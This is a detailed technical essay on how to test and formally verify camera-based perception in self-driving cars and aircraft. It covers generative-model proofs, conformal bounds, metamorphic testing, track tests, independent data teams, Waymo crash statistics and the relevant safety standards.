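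*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* presents generated hazards as sequences of images, including a horse in city traffic, rocks falling onto a mountain road and a rear-end collision. The engineers judge them by whether the events look plausible and follow in the right order. On a separate benchmark of 118 driving videos, the model scored 78.0, the best of the seven models compared. That score averages qualities such as smooth motion and a stable background. A video can score well on all of them and still show a pedestrian who is easier to detect than a real one.

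Testing a detector on a generated scene also requires a correct answer for that scene. The company could take the answer from its instructions to the generator, so if it asked for a child between the vans, the detector should find one. But if the generator left the child out, the test would wrongly count a miss. To catch such errors in thousands of scenes, the company might run its labeling model on the images and discard every scene in which the model finds no child. That would remove the scenes without a child, but also those in which the labeling model overlooks the child. As with the cyclists missing from the scenario library, the detector's score would be too high if both models tend to overlook the same children.

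## Formal proofs about images a model has generated

The carmaker learns only about the generated scenes it tests, however many there are. A formal proof covers a whole set of inputs at once. Software calculates limits on what a network can output for any input in the set. If every output within those limits is acceptable, no input in the set can cause a failure. To calculate the limits, the software needs a mathematical description of the set.

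The set of inputs that a formal proof must cover is easy to define for a controller that receives numbers, such as a speed between 10 and 12 meters per second. For a camera-based controller, the set should contain every picture the camera might take, and nobody can write down which combinations of pixels those are. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, give the example of requiring a network to recognize every image of a car 5 meters ahead. Such images vary with the car, the weather and everything else on the road. The paper instead requires the network to recognize every image that a particular generative network can produce for a distance of 5 meters. Software can analyze that set because the generator is a mathematical function.

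### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proposed this approach and tried it on a small aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 meters per second. A camera on the wing takes a picture, and software shrinks it to 8 by 16 gray pixels. From these 128 values, a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the center line, in meters, and its heading error θ, in degrees. A fixed rule then sets the steering:

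steering angle = −0.74 × estimated p − 0.44 × estimated θ.

To describe the possible images, the researchers trained a *generative adversarial network* on 10,000 pictures with known positions and headings. One part, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network misclassifies as training pictures, while the second network learns to tell the two apart. The generator's inputs are the position, the heading and two *latent variables*, numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a dash of the center line is in view.

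The researchers fed the generator's output straight into the controller, so the combined network takes four numbers instead of 128 pixels. The proof then proceeds in steps:

1. Divide the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells.
2. For each cell, calculate the smallest and largest steering angle that the combined network can produce for any position and heading in the cell and any allowed latent values.
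3. Use the equations of motion to calculate where the aircraft could be at the next step, and mark every cell that this region touches.
4. Repeat the calculation from the marked cells.

Suppose the aircraft is 5 meters to one side of the center and pointing straight ahead. If the generated images lead the network to estimate positions between 4.6 and 5.4 meters and headings between −1 and 1 degree, the rule steers between 3.0 and 4.4 degrees toward the center. Over the next second, the aircraft's heading turns by about that much. The calculation keeps all the headings in this range, so it covers every position the combined system could reach, though it can also include some the aircraft would never reach.

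The main property Katz and colleagues checked was that the aircraft stays on the runway, within 10 meters of the center line. They proved this for every starting position on the runway, provided the heading error is reasonably small. The result was inconclusive for aircraft near the edge and pointing outward, which probably have too little room to turn. The researchers also showed that an aircraft starting on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees reaches a region near the center within 16 seconds and stays there.

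Before the proof, simulated runs from nine starting positions had all succeeded. The proof covers every position in between and every allowed latent value at each step, which no number of simulated runs could do. The standard of correctness is also better than in an ordinary test. "Within 10 meters of the center line" is a written requirement that doesn't depend on how an annotator marked an image, so only the images still come from the dataset.

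### Distance to the nearest generated image

If a generator also produces impossible images, the proof becomes harder because the controller has to handle them too. If the generator leaves out possible images, the proof doesn't cover them, and the result doesn't show that they are missing. Katz and colleagues therefore measured *recall*, the share of training images that the generator can reproduce to within a chosen distance. For each training image, verification software searches for the closest image the generator can produce. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1.

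The researchers compared two simplified generators, and the metric detected a real fault in one of them. That generator drew only the gaps between the center-line dashes, and its distances were clearly larger. The researchers used the other one for the proof.

But recall measures distances only from images in the collection. All 10,000 came from a 200-meter stretch of one runway, simulated in X-Plane 11, a flight simulator. If snow covers the center line farther along the runway, no training image shows it and there is no distance to calculate, so a generator could have perfect recall without ever drawing snow. Katz and colleagues state that they assume the training images are a representative sample of what the camera will see. They leave other weather and times of day to future work.

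Even a small distance between a generated image and a real one leaves some doubt, because the proof covers only the generated image and a network can respond differently to two very similar images. The paper cites earlier work that found sequences of image noise that could steer a taxiing aircraft off the runway.

The researchers also adjusted the set of images after seeing their first results. The generator often produced flawed pictures when a latent variable was near its limit of −1 or 1, so they narrowed the range to −0.8 to 0.8. This hardly changed the recall, and excluding pictures that no camera would take is reasonable. But someone had to judge which pictures those were, and the guarantee now applies only to the narrower range.

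### Tighter proofs about the same images

Much of the later work reduces the number of inconclusive cells. The original method calculates the range of steering angles for a cell and combines the extremes of that range with the extremes of position and heading, even when they can't occur together. It then rounds the result up to whole cells, and the resulting error grows with every step. Cai and colleagues kept track of which steering angle belongs to which position, and analyzed two or three steps together before rounding.

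In the taxiing case, the region where the aircraft ends up shrank from 661 cells with the original method to 383 with one-step analysis and 240 with two-step analysis. The original region was 175% larger than necessary, even though the aircraft, controller and generator were the same.

Their second case was a car that must brake before it reaches a stopped vehicle. A generator produces 32-by-32 gray images for each distance, and a grid of 10,000 cells covers distances up to 60 meters and speeds up to 30 meters per second. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) later settled every cell for the same generator by also calculating backward from collisions.

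| Method | Cells proved safe | Cells with a collision found | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, one step at a time | 0 | 3,463 | 6,537 |
| Cai and colleagues, two steps | 384 | 3,463 | 6,153 |
| Cai and colleagues, three steps | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

The result in the last row is impressive, and it took 1,043 hours of computing on a graphics processor. It leaves no cell where an undetected collision could occur, at least for the images this generator can produce. Akinwande and colleagues also compared the generator's images with camera frames it had not been trained on. The images scored 0.449 on a scale of structural similarity where 1 means identical. The generator got the average brightness about right but lost the structure of the scene, so the proof covers images that are poor likenesses of what the camera records.

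The range of the latent variables is another weak point. Cai and colleagues give the generator four latent variables and list each as a draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, but their proof covers only values between −0.01 and 0.01. All four would fall within that range in about four of every billion random draws, so the proof probably covers very little variation in how the scene looks at a given distance.

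The number of proved cells also doesn't measure how safe the car is. When Cai and colleagues cut the control rate from 20 to 10 decisions per second, they found 1.7% more unsafe cells in simulation, yet the unresolved share fell from 38.7% to 7.4% because the analysis needed fewer steps. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found the same pattern for the taxiing case in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*. The share of cells proved safe fell from 90% at one steering decision per second to 76% at ten and 0% at a hundred. Their method for continuous steering reached 84%, but the verification tools could neither confirm nor refute the approximation behind it for around 80% of cells.

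The search for failures is useful even if the generator is imperfect, because engineers can recreate a reported failure with a real camera and see whether it happens. In the braking case, though, engineers can learn little about the camera from most of the failures. With the constants Akinwande and colleagues publish, full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 meters per second squared, so it needs 57 meters to stop from 30 meters per second. Averaged over all speeds in the grid, the stopping distance is about 19 of the 60 meters, so no controller could prevent a collision in nearly a third of the grid. These unavoidable collisions account for roughly nine in ten of the 3,464 failing cells.

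### Bounding the gap between generated and real images

More recent generators imitate the camera better. Akinwande and colleagues trained a small world model that scored 0.713 on the gray braking images and 0.823 on color ones. Its latent variables stand for physical quantities such as lighting, which is an advantage over latent variables without a meaning because a reviewer can see which conditions a proof covers and object that fog is missing. On the color images, the researchers have proved 4,677 cells safe so far, with 1,825 unresolved. They say that no formal guarantee connects the model with the camera it replaces, and that all their frames were simulated.

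Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured the gap by its effect on the controller. They ran the controller on camera frames and on generated images for the same states, and compared the braking commands, which range from 0 to 1. The average difference was 0.025 for their world model and 0.123 for a generative adversarial network. These are averages over test frames, but a proof needs a limit that holds for every frame. Their model also generates only one image for each state, which makes proofs easier but means they don't cover variation in lighting or in the look of the car ahead.

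*Conformal prediction* can supply a limit that holds with a stated probability. Suppose engineers take 999 new pictures on the runway, measure the aircraft's true position for each, and sort the network's 999 errors from smallest to largest. With at least 95% probability, the error on the next picture is no larger than the 950th. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses such limits to calculate reachable positions. Its method doesn't need a generator because it puts a limit directly on the error in the estimated state. Engineers could also use conformal prediction to put a limit on the difference between the steering commands for real and generated images.

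Either limit needs real pictures with independently measured positions. It also needs *exchangeability*, as *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes. The new picture and the 999 earlier ones must be equally likely in any order, as they are when all are drawn at random from the same conditions. Pictures from one sunny stretch of runway therefore provide no limit for a rainy one. The distance between source and road poses the same obstacle for the limit on a test score.

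The probability also applies to one picture, whereas a landing or a braking maneuver involves many. For 95% confidence over 16 steering decisions, a simple, conservative calculation divides the 5% failure probability equally among them, which allows about 0.31% each. That takes at least 319 measured pictures, and with only that many, the limit is the largest error among them. A limit with no failure probability would be stronger, but the 2025 paper on conformal bounds says that it may be impossible without "strong and often unrealistic assumptions".

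### Starting from the camera's geometry

A proof doesn't need recorded images if engineers can calculate the image the camera will produce. *NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) does this for an aircraft approaching a runway. In an ideal pinhole camera, a point X meters to the side and Z meters ahead appears at a horizontal position proportional to X/Z. A runway's edges therefore appear 2.5 times as far apart from 400 meters away as from 1,000 meters.

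Their image has 16 by 16 pixels, and a pixel is 1 if an edge line crosses it and 0 otherwise. The researchers wrote this calculation as a neural network, with weights derived from the geometry rather than from training, and joined it to the landing controller. They divided the possible views into 16³ = 4,096 regions and looked for any that could lead to a specified unsafe state within 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each. They report that the controller was safe and that checking took an average of 76 seconds per region, though they show running times for only 100 random regions and the first 500.

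Here a short list of assumptions replaces the dataset. The camera is an ideal pinhole with a known focal length, the runway is flat with two straight edges of known length and position, and nothing else appears in the image. A surveyor can measure the runway and a laboratory can test the lens, and neither check depends on what a recording car filmed. The assumptions are strict, and Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that their model can't include image noise or shapes more complex than simple lines. A real aircraft would also need software to turn a photograph into this line drawing, and the proof doesn't cover that software's mistakes on a worn or wet runway.

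Later work extends the method to other known shapes. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) divides a scene into parts, calculates how each part moves in the image, and recombines the parts. It demonstrates the method on simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) combines a physical model of how images form with a learned estimator, and certifies limits on the estimator's error.

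All of these proofs require a shape that someone can specify. Runways suit them because they have published dimensions and markings designed for pilots to recognize. Engineers could write the same kind of equations for one mannequin in one coat, but the proof would hold only for that mannequin. To cover pedestrians, they would have to describe every posture, body, garment and partial view, which brings back the problem of defining a pedestrian. Training a generator on the carmaker's recordings avoids the need for that description. But the training requires the pedestrian's location in each image, and the annotators drew no box around the child between the vans. The generator may never learn to draw her at a given distance, in which case a proof about all its images would leave her out.

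## Checks that draw on something other than the data

The annotation rule that leaves out the half-hidden child also affects the test set, the scenario library, some simulators and the proofs about generated images. To discover the omission, someone has to run an *independent check*, a test of the detector against a standard that did not come from those recordings. The standard might be human eyesight, the way solid objects move, a surveying instrument, a written description of the roads, or a count of injured people.

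### What people can still see

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases its standard on human vision. If people still recognize a car in a frosted or blurred photograph, a network should recognize it too.

The researchers chose the disturbances using CV-HAZOP, a checklist of things that can go wrong between a light source and a vision program. They chose eight, including frost, defocus blur, low contrast and changes in brightness, and made 1,000 pairs of original and degraded ImageNet photographs for each. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds and answered whether it showed a car. Five people judged each image, and about 2,000 people gave 80,000 answers in all.

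The same amount of added frost can ruin one picture and barely affect another, so Hu and colleagues measured the result instead of the setting:

visual change = 1 − VIF,

where VIF is a standard estimate of how much of the original's visual information a viewer can still get from the degraded image. They set the visual change to 0 if the disturbance is invisible or improves the picture. They then sorted the images by visual change and looked for the point at which human accuracy falls significantly below accuracy on the originals. For frost, that point is 0.84. The resulting requirement is that a network must be at least as accurate on images with frost up to 0.84 as it is on the originals.

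None of the 13 networks tested met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfall varied a lot, as these examples for recognizing cars show.

| Network and images | Disturbance | Accuracy on originals | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Noise | 99.53% | 99.08% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | Frost | 99.57% | 99.07% |
| Standard network, CIFAR-10 | JPEG compression | 99.52% | 93.59% |
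| RLAT, CIFAR-10 | Low contrast | 99.36% | 91.33% |

The result for ResNet-50 is weaker than it sounds, because the test was too small to show that any network this accurate meets the requirement. A network passes if its average drop in accuracy plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less. With noise, the drop was 0.45 percentage points and the standard deviation 0.61, which gives about 1.45. A network with no drop and the same standard deviation would still fail, at about 1.0. To pass, it would have to be a full percentage point more accurate on the noisy images than on the originals, which is impossible when accuracy on the originals is already 99.53%. The drops of 6 and 8 points on CIFAR-10 are much harder to dismiss.

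The limits also depend on the images. On CIFAR-10's tiny pictures, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. The carmaker would therefore have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera. This takes little work compared with labeling a training set, since the 5,000 answers for one disturbance take about 17 minutes of viewing time.

Human vision replaces only part of the old standard, because the company still supplies the original images and their labels. If the gap between the vans is wrongly labeled empty, a detector that reports it as empty before and after the blur counts as correct both times. Also, none of the eight disturbances hides part of a person.

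The company could learn more from the same participants by asking them about the undisturbed images. If most of them see a child after a fifth of a second, the company has good evidence against its annotation rule. The company still needs an image of such a child to show them. Human eyesight is also only a minimum standard at night, when a lidar sensor can detect a person whom a driver may not see.

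### Relations that must hold without labels

Hu and colleagues also defined a requirement that needs no labels on the test images. It compares the network's answers on the original images with its answers on the degraded ones, within the range of disturbance where people's answers stay the same. This can reveal faults that accuracy alone would not show, because correct answers gained on some images can offset those lost on others. One network ranked first of six for accuracy under noise but fifth for consistency.

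Engineers used this idea before they applied it to neural networks. *Metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen and colleagues proposed in 1998, tests programs whose correct output is unknown. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234, but knows that it must equal the sine of π − 1.234. If the program gives two different values, at least one is wrong. Similarly, mirroring an image should mirror the boxes that a pedestrian detector draws. The tester judges the outputs by these relations, which come from mathematics, physics or common sense.

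Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun tried this on the lidar software of Apollo, an open driving platform from the Chinese company Baidu, in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars* (2019). The software looks for obstacles only within a defined region around the car. Zhou and Sun added random points outside that region, like those a few insects or dust particles might produce, and checked whether obstacles inside it disappeared. They ran 1,000 pairs of scans for each number of added points.

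| Points added outside the region | Pairs in which the software lost obstacles |
|---|---|
| 10 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

Finding these failures required no obstacle labels, but someone had to decide that the added points were irrelevant, and such decisions can be wrong. For example, adding rain to a picture should not make the system miss a pedestrian, but perhaps it should make the car drive more slowly. A tester who requires identical driving in the rain will then report faults that don't exist.

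Video offers further relations because objects don't usually vanish for a thirtieth of a second. A simple rule is:

if the detector reports a pedestrian at moments t − 1 and t + 1 in nearly the same place, it must also report one there at moment t.

Engineers can write such rules in *temporal logic*, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "within the next three frames", and have software check hours of recordings against them. Adel Dokhanchi and colleagues developed a version for the output of perception systems in 2018. Daniel Kang and colleagues used short programs called *model assertions* for the same purpose. One assertion looks for boxes that flicker, and another for camera and lidar detections that disagree. For each assertion, at least 88% of the flagged outputs in hand-checked samples were real errors. The model had made some of these errors with high confidence, so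 a recording trigger based on uncertainty would miss them.

If the relation is valid, a violation shows that the system made a mistake, regardless of the labels, but compliance shows only that the system is consistent. The detector that misses the child between the vans does so in every frame and in the mirrored and blurred images, so it breaks none of these rules. If one detector loses each of 1,000 pedestrians for a single frame and another never detects 20 of them, engineers using the flicker rule would find every fault of the first and none of the second, although the second is far more dangerous.

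Comparing sensors can reveal more, if the sensors don't depend on the same labels. A lidar detector trained on the same annotators' boxes may also fail to detect the child, but engineers can use lidar without categories too. If laser pulses return from something solid in the car's path while the camera software reports free road, one of them is wrong, whether or not the category list includes the object. This check would not cover the child while she is still standing beside the path, which is when the car should start slowing down.

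Someone also has to think of a rule before it can serve as a check. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes a robotaxi that stopped for a police officer's hand signal in May 2026, lost sight of him behind crossing traffic, then rolled forward into another vehicle. Once someone has seen this happen, they can easily write the rule that a signal to stop remains valid while the officer is hidden.

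### Measuring positions instead of labeling them

On a test track, engineers can measure a pedestrian's position without relying on an annotator or a neural network. Hoss and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which a reference system and the system under test observe the same scene and software compares their results. If the reference system is a trained detector, it may share the mistakes of the system under test. An instrument that measures position avoids that problem.

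In a typical test, a dummy stands on a flat, motor-driven platform that follows a programmed path. The car carries a satellite receiver, which uses corrections from a fixed station nearby, and motion sensors that fill the gaps between satellite readings. Together they locate the car to within a few centimeters. Surveyors measure the positions of fixed objects, such as parked vans. Software then calculates the dummy's position relative to the car at each moment and compares it with the detector's output. The clocks must agree closely, because at 50 kilometers per hour a difference of 10 milliseconds shifts the car's apparent position by 14 centimeters.

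In 2019, the American Automobile Association used dummies to test the automatic emergency brakes of four new sedans. When a child dummy moved out from between two parked cars, the sedans, traveling at 20 miles per hour, hit it in 89% of the runs. Those cars are now old, so the figure is no guide to current ones. But no annotation rule could have turned a collision into a pass, because the requirement was that the car should not hit the child.

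A collision alone doesn't show that perception failed. The detector may have found the dummy promptly but still too late for the car to stop, or the braking software may have waited for a second confirmation. The measured positions help engineers distinguish these cases, because they can see how long the dummy was in view before the detector reported it.

Track tests provide evidence that is independent of the data, but only about the situations people choose to test, including the dummy, its clothes, its path and the vans. The dummy may also be easier to detect than a real child, or harder if its surface looks unnatural on camera.

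Repeating a scene doesn't add variety, and a few runs only loosely limit the possible failure rate even for that one scene. If the car brakes correctly in 20 independent runs, the lower bound on its true success rate at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/20), or about 86%, so it could still fail about 14% of the time.

Satellite receivers can also check a detector on public roads, but only for road users who carry one. A company can fit receivers to its own cars, bicycles and employees and measure how precisely the detector locates them. It can't measure how many strangers the detector misses, such as a passing child, because they don't carry its receivers.

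### A separate team with a written description

A company that needs thousands of varied real scenes could have a separate team collect them without seeing the training data. The team would receive a written description of the operational design domain, then plan its own routes, record its own images and label them.

The team can compare the recordings with the written description. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, note that ISO 21448 calls for datasets that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them. They propose deliberately searching for data on which the system performs badly. One of their tools is *k-projection coverage*, which measures how many combinations of k conditions the test data include.

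The six types of road user, five types of weather and four lighting conditions that gave the experts 120 scenarios form only 74 pairs:

6 × 5 + 6 × 4 + 5 × 4 = 74.

A well-chosen set of 30 scenes can contain all 74 pairs, because each scene covers three at once. If the recordings include cyclists and night but no cyclists at night, the team sees the gap immediately. Sahu and Carlan warn that such a program may also combine sunshine with snow and a rainbow, so people have to remove combinations that are unrealistic or too hard to find. They tried their process on software that recognizes stop signs and software that finds railway tracks, and the measured performance of both fell on the extended test data, as intended.

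This coverage is measured against the description, which has gaps of its own. In the University of York's *Data suitability* (2021), the Bosch engineer Lydia Gauerhof gives pedestrians in shorts as an example of something that might appear too rarely in a dataset. Few people would think to include bare legs in a description of the conditions of use.

The main argument for a separate team is that it might think of bare legs where the original team didn't. This depends on the two teams making different mistakes. Software engineers who commissioned several programs for one task and combined their outputs by vote also hoped that the mistakes would differ. Salay and colleagues similarly suggest building several pedestrian recognizers from different models and training sets, so that disagreement among them would warn of a possible failure.

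John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this hope in an experiment published in 1986. Working separately from the same written specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program first had to pass 200 random test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of another program, which they treated as correct.

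Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on more than 99% of the inputs. If their failures had been unrelated, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. Two of those inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

Some inputs were harder than others, so the students made mistakes on the same ones even though they had not copied from one another. Pedestrian detection also has hard inputs, such as people in dark clothes or mostly hidden by a van, so two detectors can miss the same people. The detector and the labeling model did this with the cyclists in the scenario library.

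Knight and Leveson found that the benefit of a second version cannot be calculated by multiplying the failure rates. They did not conclude that a second version is worthless. The tenfold excess comes from student programs of the 1980s, so it should not be applied to neural networks or annotation teams.

All the students in the experiment worked from the same specification, and the program used to judge their work was based on it too. If the specification had demanded the wrong launch decision, every program could have followed it perfectly, and testing them on the million inputs would have revealed no fault. A separate collection team has the same problem if it receives the old category list and the old annotators' rulebook. It will collect data with new streets, new weather and new people, but it will still draw no box around the child because it is following the old rules.

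To avoid this, the team has to write its own labeling rules from what the company wants the car to do. Both teams could then label the same 1,000 images. Wherever their labels differ, someone responsible for the car's safety would decide which answer the company wants. This person would also get an estimate of how much of the error limit comes from label disagreement. The estimate would be too low where both teams share a misunderstanding, and Knight and Leveson's result suggests that they sometimes will.

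### Counting crashes on the road

The number of people hurt doesn't depend on a category list. A crash that injures a pedestrian counts against the car even if its software classified the pedestrian as a shopping cart. Waymo publishes a comparison based on injury counts for its robotaxis. The latest covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta.

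| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Waymo's cars had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with about 93 expected for human drivers over the same distance at the benchmark rate. The company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

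The human benchmark comes from police reports and estimates of total traffic in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ between neighborhoods. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes nationwide that aren't reported to the police. This correction favors Waymo. Assuming it adds back the full 32%, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 without it, and Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower.

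An outside study supports the same conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, examined about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* adds that crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent, but that the robotaxis' overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers'.

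This is strong evidence that Waymo's service injures fewer people than average drivers do on the same kind of street. The remaining differences between the two groups, such as time of day, would have to be very large to explain an 82% reduction. But the evidence covers the whole service, including lidar, detailed maps, cautious driving rules and remote assistants, so the detector may have faults that the other parts usually compensate for.

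The figures also arrive late. Waymo (2026), posted on June 24, covered data to the end of March, and the release notes in Waymo (2025) show a similar delay a year earlier. A crash in early January therefore appears in the comparison almost six months later. The insurers' institute published its study in July 2026, at least a year and a half after the last mile it covered. No company can use such figures to decide whether to release a new version, and Waymo doesn't claim to. It calls them retrospective and, before each release, relies on a separate safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence.

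By the time the figures appear, the software has changed, and Waymo pools all versions because smaller groups would give less certain results. The fleet covered about 50 million miles between the end of March and the end of June 2026, so a new version might cover 25 million in its first six or seven weeks. Over that distance, Waymo should expect 0.65 crashes with injured pedestrians at its past rate, or 1.3 if a fault in the new detector doubled the rate. The chance of seeing no such crash would fall only from 52% to 28%, so the absence of crashes would hardly distinguish the faulty version from the old one.

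Even Waymo's whole record of 271.3 million miles is short for judging deaths. American traffic has a little over one death per 100 million miles, so at the national rate we would expect roughly three over that distance. With three expected, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%, so a record without deaths would barely count as a significant improvement. The record isn't free of deaths, since *Data*, an Arizona newspaper report, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and another car then struck and killed him. Waymo itself considers its mileage too low to compare fatal crashes separately.

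Crash rates also leave out dangerous behavior that hurts nobody. The crash reports the newspaper examined include none of the April 2026 construction-zone incidents in Phoenix that contributed to Waymo's third recall. AutoSpies reports that later in the year Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles after 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes, none of which caused a collision or an injury. The comparison covers only surface streets, so it would have excluded these freeway incidents even if they had caused crashes.

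The remaining dependence on the source is mostly geographic. The crash figures come from the places where Waymo operates, which are also where it records its data, so a low crash rate in Phoenix is excellent evidence about driving there but much weaker evidence about driving in a mountain town. Waymo's cities have hardly any snow, so neither the robotaxi nor the human crash figures cover driving in snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) object that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

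### What standards and regulations require

Rules for automated vehicles increasingly cover test data, but they mostly address keeping it separate from training data. ISO/PAS 8800, on safety and artificial intelligence in road vehicles, was published in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, a preliminary form of standard that ISO reviews after three years. Under it, a dataset has its own requirements, design, verification and maintenance, and developers should consider its independence as well as its accuracy, completeness and representativeness. Independence is meant to keep information from leaking from training data into test data, as happens when neighboring frames of one drive are split between the two.

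A company that follows ISO/PAS 8800 has to check its data, including the labels, for accuracy and completeness. This means it has to look for annotation errors and for conditions missing from the data. But it does so by comparing the data with requirements it wrote itself. If those requirements exclude people who are mostly hidden, labels that omit a mostly hidden child count as accurate.

The University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) in 2021 as non-binding guidance for building a safety case. It divides data into development, internal test and verification sets. It goes further in separating people by keeping the verification set from the developers, so that they can't adjust the model to the final test. But all three sets must meet the same data requirements, so the same category list and labeling rules can apply to each.

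UN regulations work differently because they concern the finished vehicle. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has been in force since January 2021. Its track and road tests don't depend on the manufacturer's labels, because the outside testing body sets the tests' details. The regulation doesn't prescribe how manufacturers divide or label perception data. A broader UN regulation for automated driving systems was scheduled for a vote in June 2026. The UN guidelines behind it combine an audit of the manufacturer's safety case with simulation, track tests, road tests and monitoring after sale.

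Regulation 157 is the most specific of the three on simulators. A manufacturer that uses simulation as evidence must show that the tool is valid for the relevant scenario and that its results correlate with physical tests. Under AMLAS, developers should likewise justify the claim that simulated conditions represent real ones. Comparing simulations with physical tests is an independent check, similar to the paired drives in *Sim2Val*, but it applies only to scenes that someone has staged or driven.

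A standard can require a measurement without making it independent. Hoss and colleagues reviewed a draft of UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, which called for at least the rates of missed objects and false detections. Both rates are calculated against a reference record of which objects were present, and a manufacturer's own annotators can produce that record.

The rules on data guard fairly well against shared examples but only partly against shared labels. None of the three documents requires a company to have a second team write its own category list or labeling rules. The carmaker could record its verification data on new streets, keep that data from its developers, check every label against its rulebook, and still have no box around the child. The track tests could reveal the fault, but only if the testing body places a child dummy between two vans.
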